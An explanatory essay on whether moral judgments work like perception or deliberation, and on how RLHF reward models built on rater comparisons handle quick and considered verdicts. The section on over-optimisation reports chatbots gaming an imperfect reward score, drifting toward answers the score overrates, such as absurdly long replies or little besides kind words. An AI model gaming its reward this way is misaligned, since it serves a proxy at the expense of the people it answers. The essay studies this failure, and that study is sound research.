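# Are moral judgments more like perception or deliberation, and why it matters for reward models

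## The question and what it asks

Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century over whether people perceive right and wrong, much as they see colors, or work them out by reasoning, much as they work out whether they can afford a house. Psychologists began running experiments on the question in the twentieth century. It now matters to how companies train AI systems, because a standard way to teach a chatbot which answers are better is to have people choose between two of them, and some of those choices are moral judgments.

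Suppose a man writes to a chatbot about his father, who has perhaps a week to live. The man's brother has just died, nobody has told the father, and the man wants to know whether he should. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is short and warm. It offers condolences and advises the man to keep quiet and let his father go in peace. Answer B is less comforting and mostly discusses what the father would want to know and why. It considers whether he has been asking for the son who died, whether he would want to mourn or pray for him, whether he still hopes to mend some quarrel, and what he used to think of families who hide bad news. A rater (a person paid or asked to judge AI answers for training) reads both and picks A in under a minute. The rater keeps thinking about it on the way home, and by evening would pick B.

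Only the rater's first pick enters the training data, as a label such as "A is better than B", and any second thoughts are left out. Developers fit a reward model to a large number of these labels until it can score any answer, with the answers raters preferred scoring above the ones they passed over. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls this score a surrogate objective.

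Developers have good reason to ask raters only for comparisons. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better. Liu and colleagues add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to a single correct reply. That is certainly true in the case of the dying father. But even when a comparison is easy, a rater can make a choice they would not endorse on reflection.

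The rater's first pick was also an ordinary one. Emma Levine, of the University of Chicago's business school, ran experiments on when people think it right to lie, published in 2022 as *Community standards of deception*. Most participants accepted lies to people near death, to people in a fragile emotional state, and about things the hearer could not control. The father fits all three descriptions, though silence is not quite a lie, at least until he asks where his son is. Levine's explanation, as Chicago Booth summarises it, is that people approve of a lie when the truth would do unnecessary harm, meaning that it would hurt the hearer a good deal and have little lasting value to them. That principle supports answer B as much as answer A, because B is about how much a dying man could do with the news about his son. The rater could therefore move from A to B on the same principle, after thinking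 harder about the value of the truth to him.

### Intuition and deliberation

A verdict is a judgment that an act or an answer is right, wrong, better or worse, not including the reasons for it. An intuition is a verdict that comes quickly and without conscious steps of reasoning. Deliberation is the conscious, effortful weighing of reasons, before or after a verdict. These definitions are close to those of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad attached, while the person is unaware of having searched for evidence or weighed it. Haidt counts intuition as a kind of cognition too, so the distinction between intuition and deliberation is not one between emotion and thought.

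Haidt also compared the two systems in a table. Intuition is fast, effortless, automatic and closed to inspection, and works by matching patterns. Reasoning is slow, effortful, controllable and open to inspection, and works by manipulating symbols step by step. Perception belongs with intuition, since philosophical intuitionists, in Haidt's summary, thought that people grasp moral truths by a process "more akin to perception" than to reflection. A reward model also seems to belong with intuition, because it scores an answer without first producing an argument.

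The features in each column of a table like Haidt's don't always occur together in actual moral judgments. "Perception or deliberation?" therefore combines four separate questions and has no single answer.

| Question | Like perception if | Like deliberation if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: how fast does the verdict come? | it comes at once | it takes time and effort |
| Access: can the judge state its grounds? | the judge can only guess at them | the judge can state them |
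| Responsiveness: do good reasons change it? | it stays put, as an optical illusion does | it moves |
| Authority: which verdict should count? | the quick one should | the considered one should |

### Speed and access

Speed seems the easiest of these to measure, but it is the least useful for deciding whether a judgment is more like perception or deliberation. The rater took under a minute and spent most of that time reading. Haidt concludes from experiments with words, faces and photographs that some emotional evaluation is under way within a quarter of a second. The rater may have favored answer A from its first sentence and spent the remaining time confirming the choice, or may have gone back and forth twice before choosing it, and the label would be the same.

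A fast verdict can also be a reasoned one. Cordelia Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argued that automatic judgments may come from earlier moral reasoning that has since become automatic. If Fine is right, a hospice nurse who has thought for twenty years about what to tell the dying might choose between A and B in ten seconds and then be able to defend the choice at length.

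Access concerns what the rater could say if asked. The rater would probably say "A is kinder". That may be the real ground of the verdict or just the respectable reason that came to mind most easily, and the rater may not know which. In between, a person can follow a rule they might not have been able to state, and agree with it on hearing it. *Community standards of deception* describes Levine's rules for acceptable lying this way, as rules that most people "abide by and recognize once articulated".

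The best-known examples of poor access come from two sacrificial dilemmas, test cases in which harming one person would save several. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge above the track next to a very large man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Both derive from Philippa Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which compared the driver of a runaway tram with, among others, a judge who could stop a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. Judith Jarvis Thomson's (1985) *The Trolley Problem* moved the choice from the driver to a bystander and added the man on the bridge. Everyone Thomson asked about Footbridge said that pushing him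 would be wrong, and she asked why.

Thomson's acquaintances were not a representative sample. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected responses from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent would sacrifice the one in Switch and 51 per cent would in Footbridge. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the 51 per cent may be too high for the general population. The finding that more people would sacrifice the one in Switch than in Footbridge is much more reliable, since it held in all 42 countries.

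The difference between Switch and Footbridge has proved much harder to explain than to feel. Awad and colleagues point out that the large man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the worker's death in Switch is a side effect, and that Footbridge requires the bystander to use force on somebody with their own hands. Foot began her article by remarking that we have strong intuitions about certain cases but cannot easily see the principles behind them. She had once believed that the principle was the doctrine of double effect, which says that a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but may not aim at it. By 1967 she had replaced it with the principle that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. Thomson agreed with Foot about what the tram driver may do but rejected this principle, because she thought the bystander in Switch may turn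 the trolley even though doing so kills somebody and doing nothing merely lets five people die. She proposed that people may divert an existing threat from many to few so long as the means do not seriously violate the rights of the few, as shoving a man off a bridge does. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption.

Foot and Thomson were among the most experienced moral reasoners of their time, and they were more confident in their verdicts than in any principle behind them. These verdicts are therefore much like perception in terms of access, even in people who deliberated about them for years.

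### Responsiveness and authority

The rater's verdict about the father looked like perception in its speed, but it looks like deliberation in how it responds to argument. After an hour of good arguments for B, the rater no longer prefers A. By contrast, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after a person has measured them and knows they are equal.

A change in someone's moral judgment does not by itself show that they deliberated, because perception also changes when the scene does. In one of Levine's studies, just under 23 per cent of participants thought that a manager could lie to an employee who was on a list for dismissal and came by on a Friday to ask for news. The figure rose to 52 per cent when the employee was getting married the next day, but the wedding changed the facts of the case. The rater is a stronger case, because nothing about the father changed between the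 office and home. Other people's opinions also complicate the evidence. Thomson considered a version of Switch in which the bystander can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. She did not find it obvious that the bystander may go ahead, but others told her it was clear that he may. She gave way, and only then found a reason why they might be right.

Finding out whether reasons have really changed a rater's verdict also requires asking again later, because the change may not last. In *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, the opening of Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that abstruse reasoning "may silence, without convincing an antagonist", and that its conclusions tend to vanish once people leave their studies and return to ordinary business. If a rater is argued into preferring B one evening but drifts back to A by the weekend,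 the argument changed the verdict only temporarily.

The question of authority differs from the other three because experiments on how people judge can't settle it alone. Haidt thinks reasoning is rarely the direct cause of a moral judgment, but he says this is a claim about how people judge, not how they ought to. He cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron in which people who followed their moral intuitions often brought about poor or even disastrous results in public health and other areas of policy. That favours the considered verdict. But Haidt also cites studies in which people who had to search for reasons for their attitudes temporarily changed those attitudes, so some second thoughts may be a by-product of being asked to have them. The rater may have come to see that the father has a claim to know about his own son, or may have talked themselves into the answer that looks more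 thorough. A developer who allows one minute for each pair and keeps the result has sided with the quick verdict, intentionally or not.

### The older dispute

Eighteenth-century philosophers argued mainly about where moral verdicts come from. Rationalists, among whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and John Balguy, held that people make them by reason alone. Francis Hutcheson, whose readers included Hume and Adam Smith according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, held that people have a moral sense, which makes them feel approval at kindness and disapproval at vice. Hume sided with Hutcheson. But on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he thought reason must first discover the facts, and that the feeling that then decides the matter comes from an imaginative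 and unbiased point of view. A person might need a whole afternoon to reach that point of view, so on Hume's account a rater who switches from response A to response B on the way home may be seeing the case better.

Before 2001, psychologists leaned towards the rationalist view, largely because of Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that feelings play a part in moral decisions but that reasoning makes them. He interviewed children and adults about moral dilemmas, the most famous of which is about a man named Heinz, who must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop and steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted the replies into six levels of increasing sophistication, and focused more on how people argued than on whether they would let Heinz steal. The labels used to train reward models record the choice but leave out the argument.

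Haidt argued in 2001 that people mostly come up with reasons after they have reached a moral verdict. He objected to both the opposing theory and the interviews used to support it. An interviewer who keeps challenging a person's judgment forces that person to reason, and may then conclude that moral judgment consists of reasoning. A rating task could mislead in the opposite direction, because people who have a minute to answer with one click will seem to perceive right and wrong, even if they would have deliberated given the chance.

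## How a reward model turns verdicts into a score

A rater's click records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much or how the rater decided. To turn many clicks into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. The model has no term for how long a rater thought or who the rater was, so verdicts reached in very different ways can produce the same score.

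### From a click to a score

The process starts with a prompt, such as the man's question about his father, and two or more answers from a chatbot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Anthropic asked raters of its early Claude models to rate their preference on an eight-point scale. But Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, that almost everyone then reduces the raters' judgments to "chosen" and "rejected".

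The reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. This makes it a scalar reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into a prediction about the label:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a label favours A. Equal scores give A a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives it 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Because the label records only which answer the rater prefers, a rater who thinks both answers to the grieving man are wrong can't record that view.

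Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual labels as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

N is the number of labelled pairs, Σ means the sum over all of them, log is the natural logarithm, and P comes from the formula above. A pair's term is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher.

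Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about the father and 75 choose A. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.75. That requires exp(r_A − r_B) to equal 0.75/0.25, or 3, so the fitted gap is ln 3, about 1.10. The average loss is then 0.56, compared with 0.69 for no gap. A gap of 3 would raise the loss to 0.80, because it makes the 25 labels for B too improbable.

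When developers train the chatbot against these scores, they usually add a penalty for changing it too much:

Objective = average score − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities of giving various answers have moved from their starting values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need a penalty like this because scores become less reliable as the chatbot's answers become less like the ones raters saw.

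### Three ways to get 75 per cent

At least three different groups of raters could have produced those 75 labels for A. In the first, every rater finds the choice hard and would pick A three times out of four. In the second, three quarters of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. In the third, every rater picks A at a glance, but half of them would switch to B on reflection. If the developer collected half of the labels quickly and half after reflection from this third group, all 50 quick labels would be for A, and the 50 considered ones would split 25 to 25.

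The fitted gap is 1.10 in all three cases, though the developer would want to respond differently to each. If every rater wavers, the answers are probably close and either will do. If raters are firmly divided, the chatbot might do better to ask the man what his father would have wanted. If raters change their minds, the 75 per cent depends on how many labels the developer collected at each stage. Fitting only the considered labels would give a gap of zero, while fitting only the quick ones would push the gap up without limit, because no finite gap predicts a unanimous vote with certainty. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 1.10 more precise.

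Raters often disagree firmly in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement between raters into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as vague requests and differing tastes in style, rather than simple noise. Standard Bradley-Terry reward models failed to account for these disagreements.

### What the method assumes, and a defence of it

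Anyone who reads the score as a measure of what people value has to assume that the rater had a preference before being asked, that the label captures it, that one number can represent it, and that any label at odds with that number is noise. Lambert traces the case for a single number to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. One axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences raters give, which drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and reduce many qualities to one number.

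Some preferences may be constructed, meaning that a person forms them only when asked, from whatever is salient at the time. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) cite earlier psychological work on such preferences in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Their own experiment showed that changing what people believe about an AI agent's abilities changes which of its actions they prefer. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland, and the short road is better only if the driver is good enough. A rater might likewise pick answer A about the father because they doubt that a chatbot could handle the conversation that B would start. The label would then reflect a guess about chatbots' abilities as well as a view about honesty to the dying.

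But a reward model can also learn from considered judgments. A developer could give raters an hour and the best arguments on both sides, then train a model to predict their verdicts. The model would still output a score without an argument, and that score would represent the raters' conclusion regardless of how they reached it. Fine's experienced judge might likewise give a quick verdict without an argument, even though the verdict comes from earlier reasoning.

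Mathematical results also support this defence. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if unrecorded influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned scores rank answers by average utility. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, showed that if raters are equally inattentive to every pair and have no other bias, the gaps between scores shrink but the order stays the same.

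The defence succeeds against the claim that a scalar score can only represent intuition. But the developer must still collect the right labels, and the mathematical results depend on errors being spread evenly, which is doubtful for moral questions. The warmth of answer A is obvious in the first line, while the case for B took the rater an evening to appreciate, so hurried raters would probably err towards A.

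### Hidden context and attention

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is hidden context, and so is whether they had time to reflect. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent vote against the information, the fitted gap in score is ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of leaving it out. But suppose the information gives each poor student 20 points of benefit and each rich one 1 point of annoyance. Including it would then gain 3.2 points per student on average, but that gain can't be recovered from the labels.

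If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of votes each wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank answers correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data.

They then looked at a real case of hidden context, an Anthropic dataset in which half of the labels mark the more helpful answer and half mark the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4 per cent of the time. A model trained on both sets, with nothing to distinguish them, did so 25.1 per cent of the time. A dataset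 that mixed quick and considered verdicts could produce a similar compromise that matches neither standard.

Their remedy was a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a developer can judge answers by the bottom of the range. One version cut the 25.1 per cent to 13.4 and picked the more helpful answer 66.2 per cent of the time, against 68.2 for the ordinary model. A wide range is a sign that the labels conflict, but it doesn't show which of them to follow.

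Xing treats the rater's attention as a hidden variable of this kind. In Xing's model, a label depends on three things:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × considered gap

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The considered gap is the difference in value that a rater would see after processing all the relevant information. Attention is how much of that difference affects the choice, and the default covers habits such as picking the more familiar format. An even split between two answers can therefore mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters missed. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as ties. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which case it was, because any set of values can fit the data with a suitable choice of defaults.

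Uneven attention can put answers in the wrong order even when most voters prefer the better answer in every pair. Suppose the best of three answers beats each of the other two with 60 per cent of the votes, and the middle one beats the worst with 88 per cent, because the worst answer's faults are easy to see next to the middle one. The middle answer then averages 64 per cent of the votes and the best answer 60, so the middle answer gets the highest score. Inattention also makes labels less informative, and when attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better.

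The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than the theoretical case for it. If attention varies from pair to pair, the votes should contain cycles, patterns that no single set of scores can reproduce. Xing looked for them in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two AI models. Cycles made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, when sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5 per cent. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts could also cause it. The test also compared whole models, which averages over easy and hard questions, so it gives little idea of how often raters miss what matters in a moral question.

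### What the reward model brings to the labels

A reward model is usually built on a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and that earlier training influences some of its scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

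For the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were of medium size, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread). On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

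Different labels can't explain all of this, because differences remained when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical labels. With about 77,000 labelled pairs, the difference between the models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

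One-word replies are very different from advice to a grieving son. But ordinary preference data probably contains few labels that bear on either the greatest thing ever or deathbed news. On moral questions that raters seldom see, the reward model's scores may depend more on its base model than on anyone's verdict, quick or considered.

Reward models also score some pairs contrary to the labels they were trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small open reward model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in the Anthropic dataset. The model scored the chosen answer higher in 57 per cent of pairs before training and 74 per cent afterwards. The remaining 26 per cent included pairs that the model had got right before training, which made up 8 per cent of the dataset.

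Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but some of the resisted labels may have been bad. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo assess the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference in 73 per cent of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label for 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after training, but for only 34 per cent of those where the reward model matched it neither time. The raters may have been careless with the pairs in the. second group, or the two AI models may share a bias that the raters lacked. Revel and colleagues found signs that noisy labels were partly responsible, which is plausible given measurements of how often raters contradict themselves. If the resisted labels were hasty picks, the reward model could be closer to the raters' considered verdicts than the labels are, but nobody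 asked the raters again to check.

### Training hard against an imperfect score

A score can be accurate on average and still be bad to train against. As Liu and colleagues explain, training a chatbot to score well pushes it towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, each making up 49 per cent of the chatbot's output, and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third makes up 2 per cent and has a true acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Before training, the score looks useful because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third is rare, but hard training makes the third answer common.

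Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, which they call over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method the true gain followed a simple curve:

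gain = d × (a − b × d)

In this formula, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls, even though the smaller model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a chatbot against a score, gave a different curve that also rose and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

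Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data. If the longer answers that raters saw were always better, the reward model may give high scores to absurdly long ones. Similarly, if raters liked answers with a few kind words to the grieving man, the chatbot could end up offering him little besides kind words.

More labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that rule held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The same relationship held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

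Both studies used a reward model in place of human raters, so they measured how far a chatbot's answers can depart from the labels. They could not measure any difference between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues describe as a separate source of over-optimisation. If every rater clicks A at a glance but half would later switch to B, a reward model could predict every click correctly and the chatbot trained on it would still give an answer that half the raters would no longer choose.

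## The claim that people perceive right and wrong

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave what is now the standard example of seeing that something is wrong. A passer-by comes across some young hoodlums pouring gasoline on a cat and setting it alight, and doesn't seem to need any reasoning to know that this is wrong. Defenders of moral perception, including Robert Audi and Sarah McGrath, take that impression literally. *Seeing Wrongness* (Toribio, 2024) describes their view as the claim that the passer-by sees the wrongness in the same robust sense as the fire. Harman disagreed, because he thought the passer-by's existing moral outlook was enough to explain the reaction.

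The view is attractive partly because it would explain where moral knowledge starts. An argument for a moral conclusion seems to need a moral premise, which needs its own argument. If people can simply see that burning the cat is wrong, they have a premise that needs no argument.

### Wrongness, attention and emotion

Philosophers disagree about what this kind of seeing involves. The boldest view is that the act literally looks wrong to the passer-by, in the way that a tree may look like a Scots pine to a trained forester. Toribio sets out several objections to this view. Perception requires causal contact with the thing perceived, and wrongness doesn't seem to cause anything. Unlike a pine, it also has no typical look. And if a passer-by watched the cat burn and saw nothing wrong, nobody would conclude that their eyesight was defective.

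Another objection is that the passer-by must already have moral beliefs, and that these beliefs explain the reaction better than vision does. This objection seems weaker, since foresters also have to learn about pines before they can recognise one at a glance. But there is little evidence for the bold version. Hutton (2023) points out in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that its defenders have found no experimental evidence of perceptual experiences with moral content.

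Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, defend a more modest version. They claim that people's attention tends to go to morally relevant features, and that changing what people attend to can change their verdicts. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. Discomfort is an ordinary fact that Joan can perceive, so this version doesn't require anyone to see wrongness itself.

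The best evidence for this claim comes from an experiment on generosity that Vance and Werner describe. Participants had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject a proposed division of money with an anonymous partner. With 1.5 seconds, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's. With 10 seconds, the first look made no difference. In some trials the experimenters randomly chose which payoff participants had to look at first, and this also affected their generosity. Attention therefore influenced the choice and didn't just reveal who was already generous. It may also influence hurried raters, though dividing money is a much simpler task than judging advice to a grieving son.

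Hutton accepts that attention works this way but argues that attention alone can't produce a moral judgment. Joan might notice the woman's discomfort and still not think that she ought to give up her seat. Attention also doesn't easily explain why an experience sometimes overturns a person's moral beliefs. Hutton's example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that progress could justify capital punishment, and then watched an execution in Paris. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads, so paying closer attention to that fact should not have changed his mind. Hutton thinks Tolstoy's horror changed it. On this emotional version of the claim, people with a good upbringing learn to respond to situations with emotions that fit them, and those emotions give them a reason to believe that an act is wrong.

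Tolstoy's story is weak evidence by itself, because he wrote it about two decades later and may have simplified what happened. But the emotional version fits a wider range of cases than the other two. A remark may offend only people who know the history behind a phrase, and emotions can draw on memory and background knowledge as well as on what someone sees. Emotions also respond to new information. Hutton notes that someone's anger at an insult may fade once they see the speaker's wry smile and realise it was a joke.

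None of this shows that people should trust an emotional response over a considered belief when the two conflict. Huckleberry Finn believes he has a duty to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but feels too guilty to do it, and most readers think he is right to act on the guilt. Hutton also mentions people who have learned to feel disgust at harmless sexual preferences, and in their case the considered belief may be the better guide. Hutton argues that people can still form mostly reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions if they notice when they have reason to discount an emotion, but noticing this seems a lot like deliberation.

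### The moral pop-out experiments

Vance and Werner also cite experiments in which people seem to detect moral words more easily than other words. In *The moral pop-out effect* (Gantman and Van Bavel, 2014), participants saw a string of letters for a few hundredths of a second and then said whether it was a word. A row of ampersands replaced each string so that participants couldn't keep reading an after-image. Some of the words were moral, such as "kill" and "should", and others were not, such as "die" and "could". The two sets were similar in length and in how common they are in English. Participants correctly identified moral words more often, but only when the words appeared for roughly 40 to 60 milliseconds. They missed words shown more briefly and could read almost all of those shown longer.

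The effect is small. Gantman and Van Bavel's *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* reports a replication in which 79 students saw each string for 40 milliseconds. The students detected 63 per cent of the moral words and 58 per cent of the others, a difference of about two words per student if half of the 82 words were moral. The researchers added 40 of the students after analysing results from the first 39, which makes chance findings more likely, but the statistical evidence was strong enough that this probably doesn't explain the difference.

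The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that the effect comes from memory rather than vision. People recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", because the first word brings related words to mind. Moral words such as "crime" and "guilty" are related to one another, whereas the comparison words had little in common. Firestone and Scholl replicated the original effect and then, as Toribio reports, found similar effects for words about fashion and transport, such as "pyjamas" and "car". People presumably have no special sensitivity to fashion or transport, so these results suggest that any set of related words would pop out.

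The researchers who discovered the effect replied that similar results can have different causes. They pointed out that Firestone and Scholl had not randomly assigned participants to the moral, fashion and transport experiments, and had compared the results only by looking at them side by side. They also doubted that "kill" and "just" are related in memory in the way that "pilot" and "airport" are. They agreed that memory contributes to the effect, but thought that people also detect moral words more easily because morality matters to them.

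Their replication included a test of that idea. Before the word task, students looked at a poster of eleven wanted murderers. In one version the word "arrested" appeared across eight of the faces, and in the other across only two. Students who saw eight arrests then detected fewer moral words, which Gantman and Van Bavel attribute to the poster having satisfied their desire for justice. Word association might also explain the result, because the poster with two arrests left six more murderers at large and could have kept crime on the students' minds, even though the other poster repeated a crime-related word more often.

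Another experiment, published in 2020, also found that people identify moral words more often, so the effect looks real, but its cause is still disputed. Toribio favours the memory explanation, which seems simpler but may be incomplete. Even a purely visual effect would only weakly support moral perception, because recognising the word "murder" is very different from recognising that an act is wrong.

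### Noticing and deciding

The subway example separates two tasks that are often both called "judgment". Joan first has to notice that the woman is uncomfortable, and then decide whether that is a good enough reason to give up her seat. John doesn't notice, so he never reaches the second task. He might give the right answer if someone described the scene to him and asked what he should do.

Most of the cases that philosophers and psychologists use don't test whether people notice what matters morally. Switch, Footbridge and Kohlberg's story about Heinz all state the relevant facts outright. Such cases are good for studying how people weigh considerations, but they can't show how people notice those considerations in the first place. People might well perceive what matters and then deliberate about what to do.

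People can be slow to notice something and then quick to decide. Suppose the man's message about his father ran to two pages and mentioned in passing that his father keeps asking whether the phone has rung. One rater might see at once that the father is waiting to hear from his other son. Another might realise it only on the way home, after wondering what else the father could have meant. The second rater had to deliberate in order to notice this, but may then have reached a verdict immediately.

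Comparing two answers can also make relevant considerations easier to notice. Answer B lists what the father might want to know and why, so a rater who reads it carefully doesn't have to think of those things alone. If neither answer had mentioned the phone, the rater would have had to notice that without help, and the label would not have recorded it.

### Testing AI models on noticing

Tests of moral judgment in AI models have mostly used tidy cases too. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people on two sets of twelve short scenarios. The first set came from published research and made the morally relevant features fairly obvious. For the second, the researchers took unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and kept irrelevant details. Models and people had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain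 why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help.

Nearly 600 members of the public then judged each set of responses in pairs, without knowing which came from a model. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, as developers do with raters' labels. For the first task, identifying the relevant features, the table shows the chance, calculated from their results, that a judge would prefer the model's response to the ordinary person's.

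| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new ones, three models did worse than people at identifying the features that mattered, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing them. No model differed clearly from people in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. One would expect these results if the published scenarios came with the relevant features already picked out. The published scenarios may also have been in the models' training data, which could have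 helped.

Kilov and colleagues compared the models with the best of several human responses to each scenario, rather than a typical one. They did this for both sets, so it doesn't easily explain why the models did worse on the second. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on the new scenarios, which may mean that training in ethics doesn't make people better at noticing what is morally relevant, or that the judges couldn't tell when it had.

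All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The results are therefore better evidence of the weakness of tidy tests than of what AI can notice now. Even the new scenarios made noticing easier than in real life, because the instructions told everyone to look for morally relevant features, which nobody asked John to do on the subway.

### What the perceptual view predicts about learning

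If moral judgment is like perception, people should be able to learn it from examples without learning rules. Vance and Werner compare moral sensitivity to the expertise of bird-watchers, who can identify a bird they have never seen without consulting a list of its features. McHugh (2021) similarly treats moral judgment as a skill of categorizing, which becomes reliable and habitual through repetition. Other researchers trace moral intuitions to reinforcement learning, in which past rewards and punishments shape later responses.

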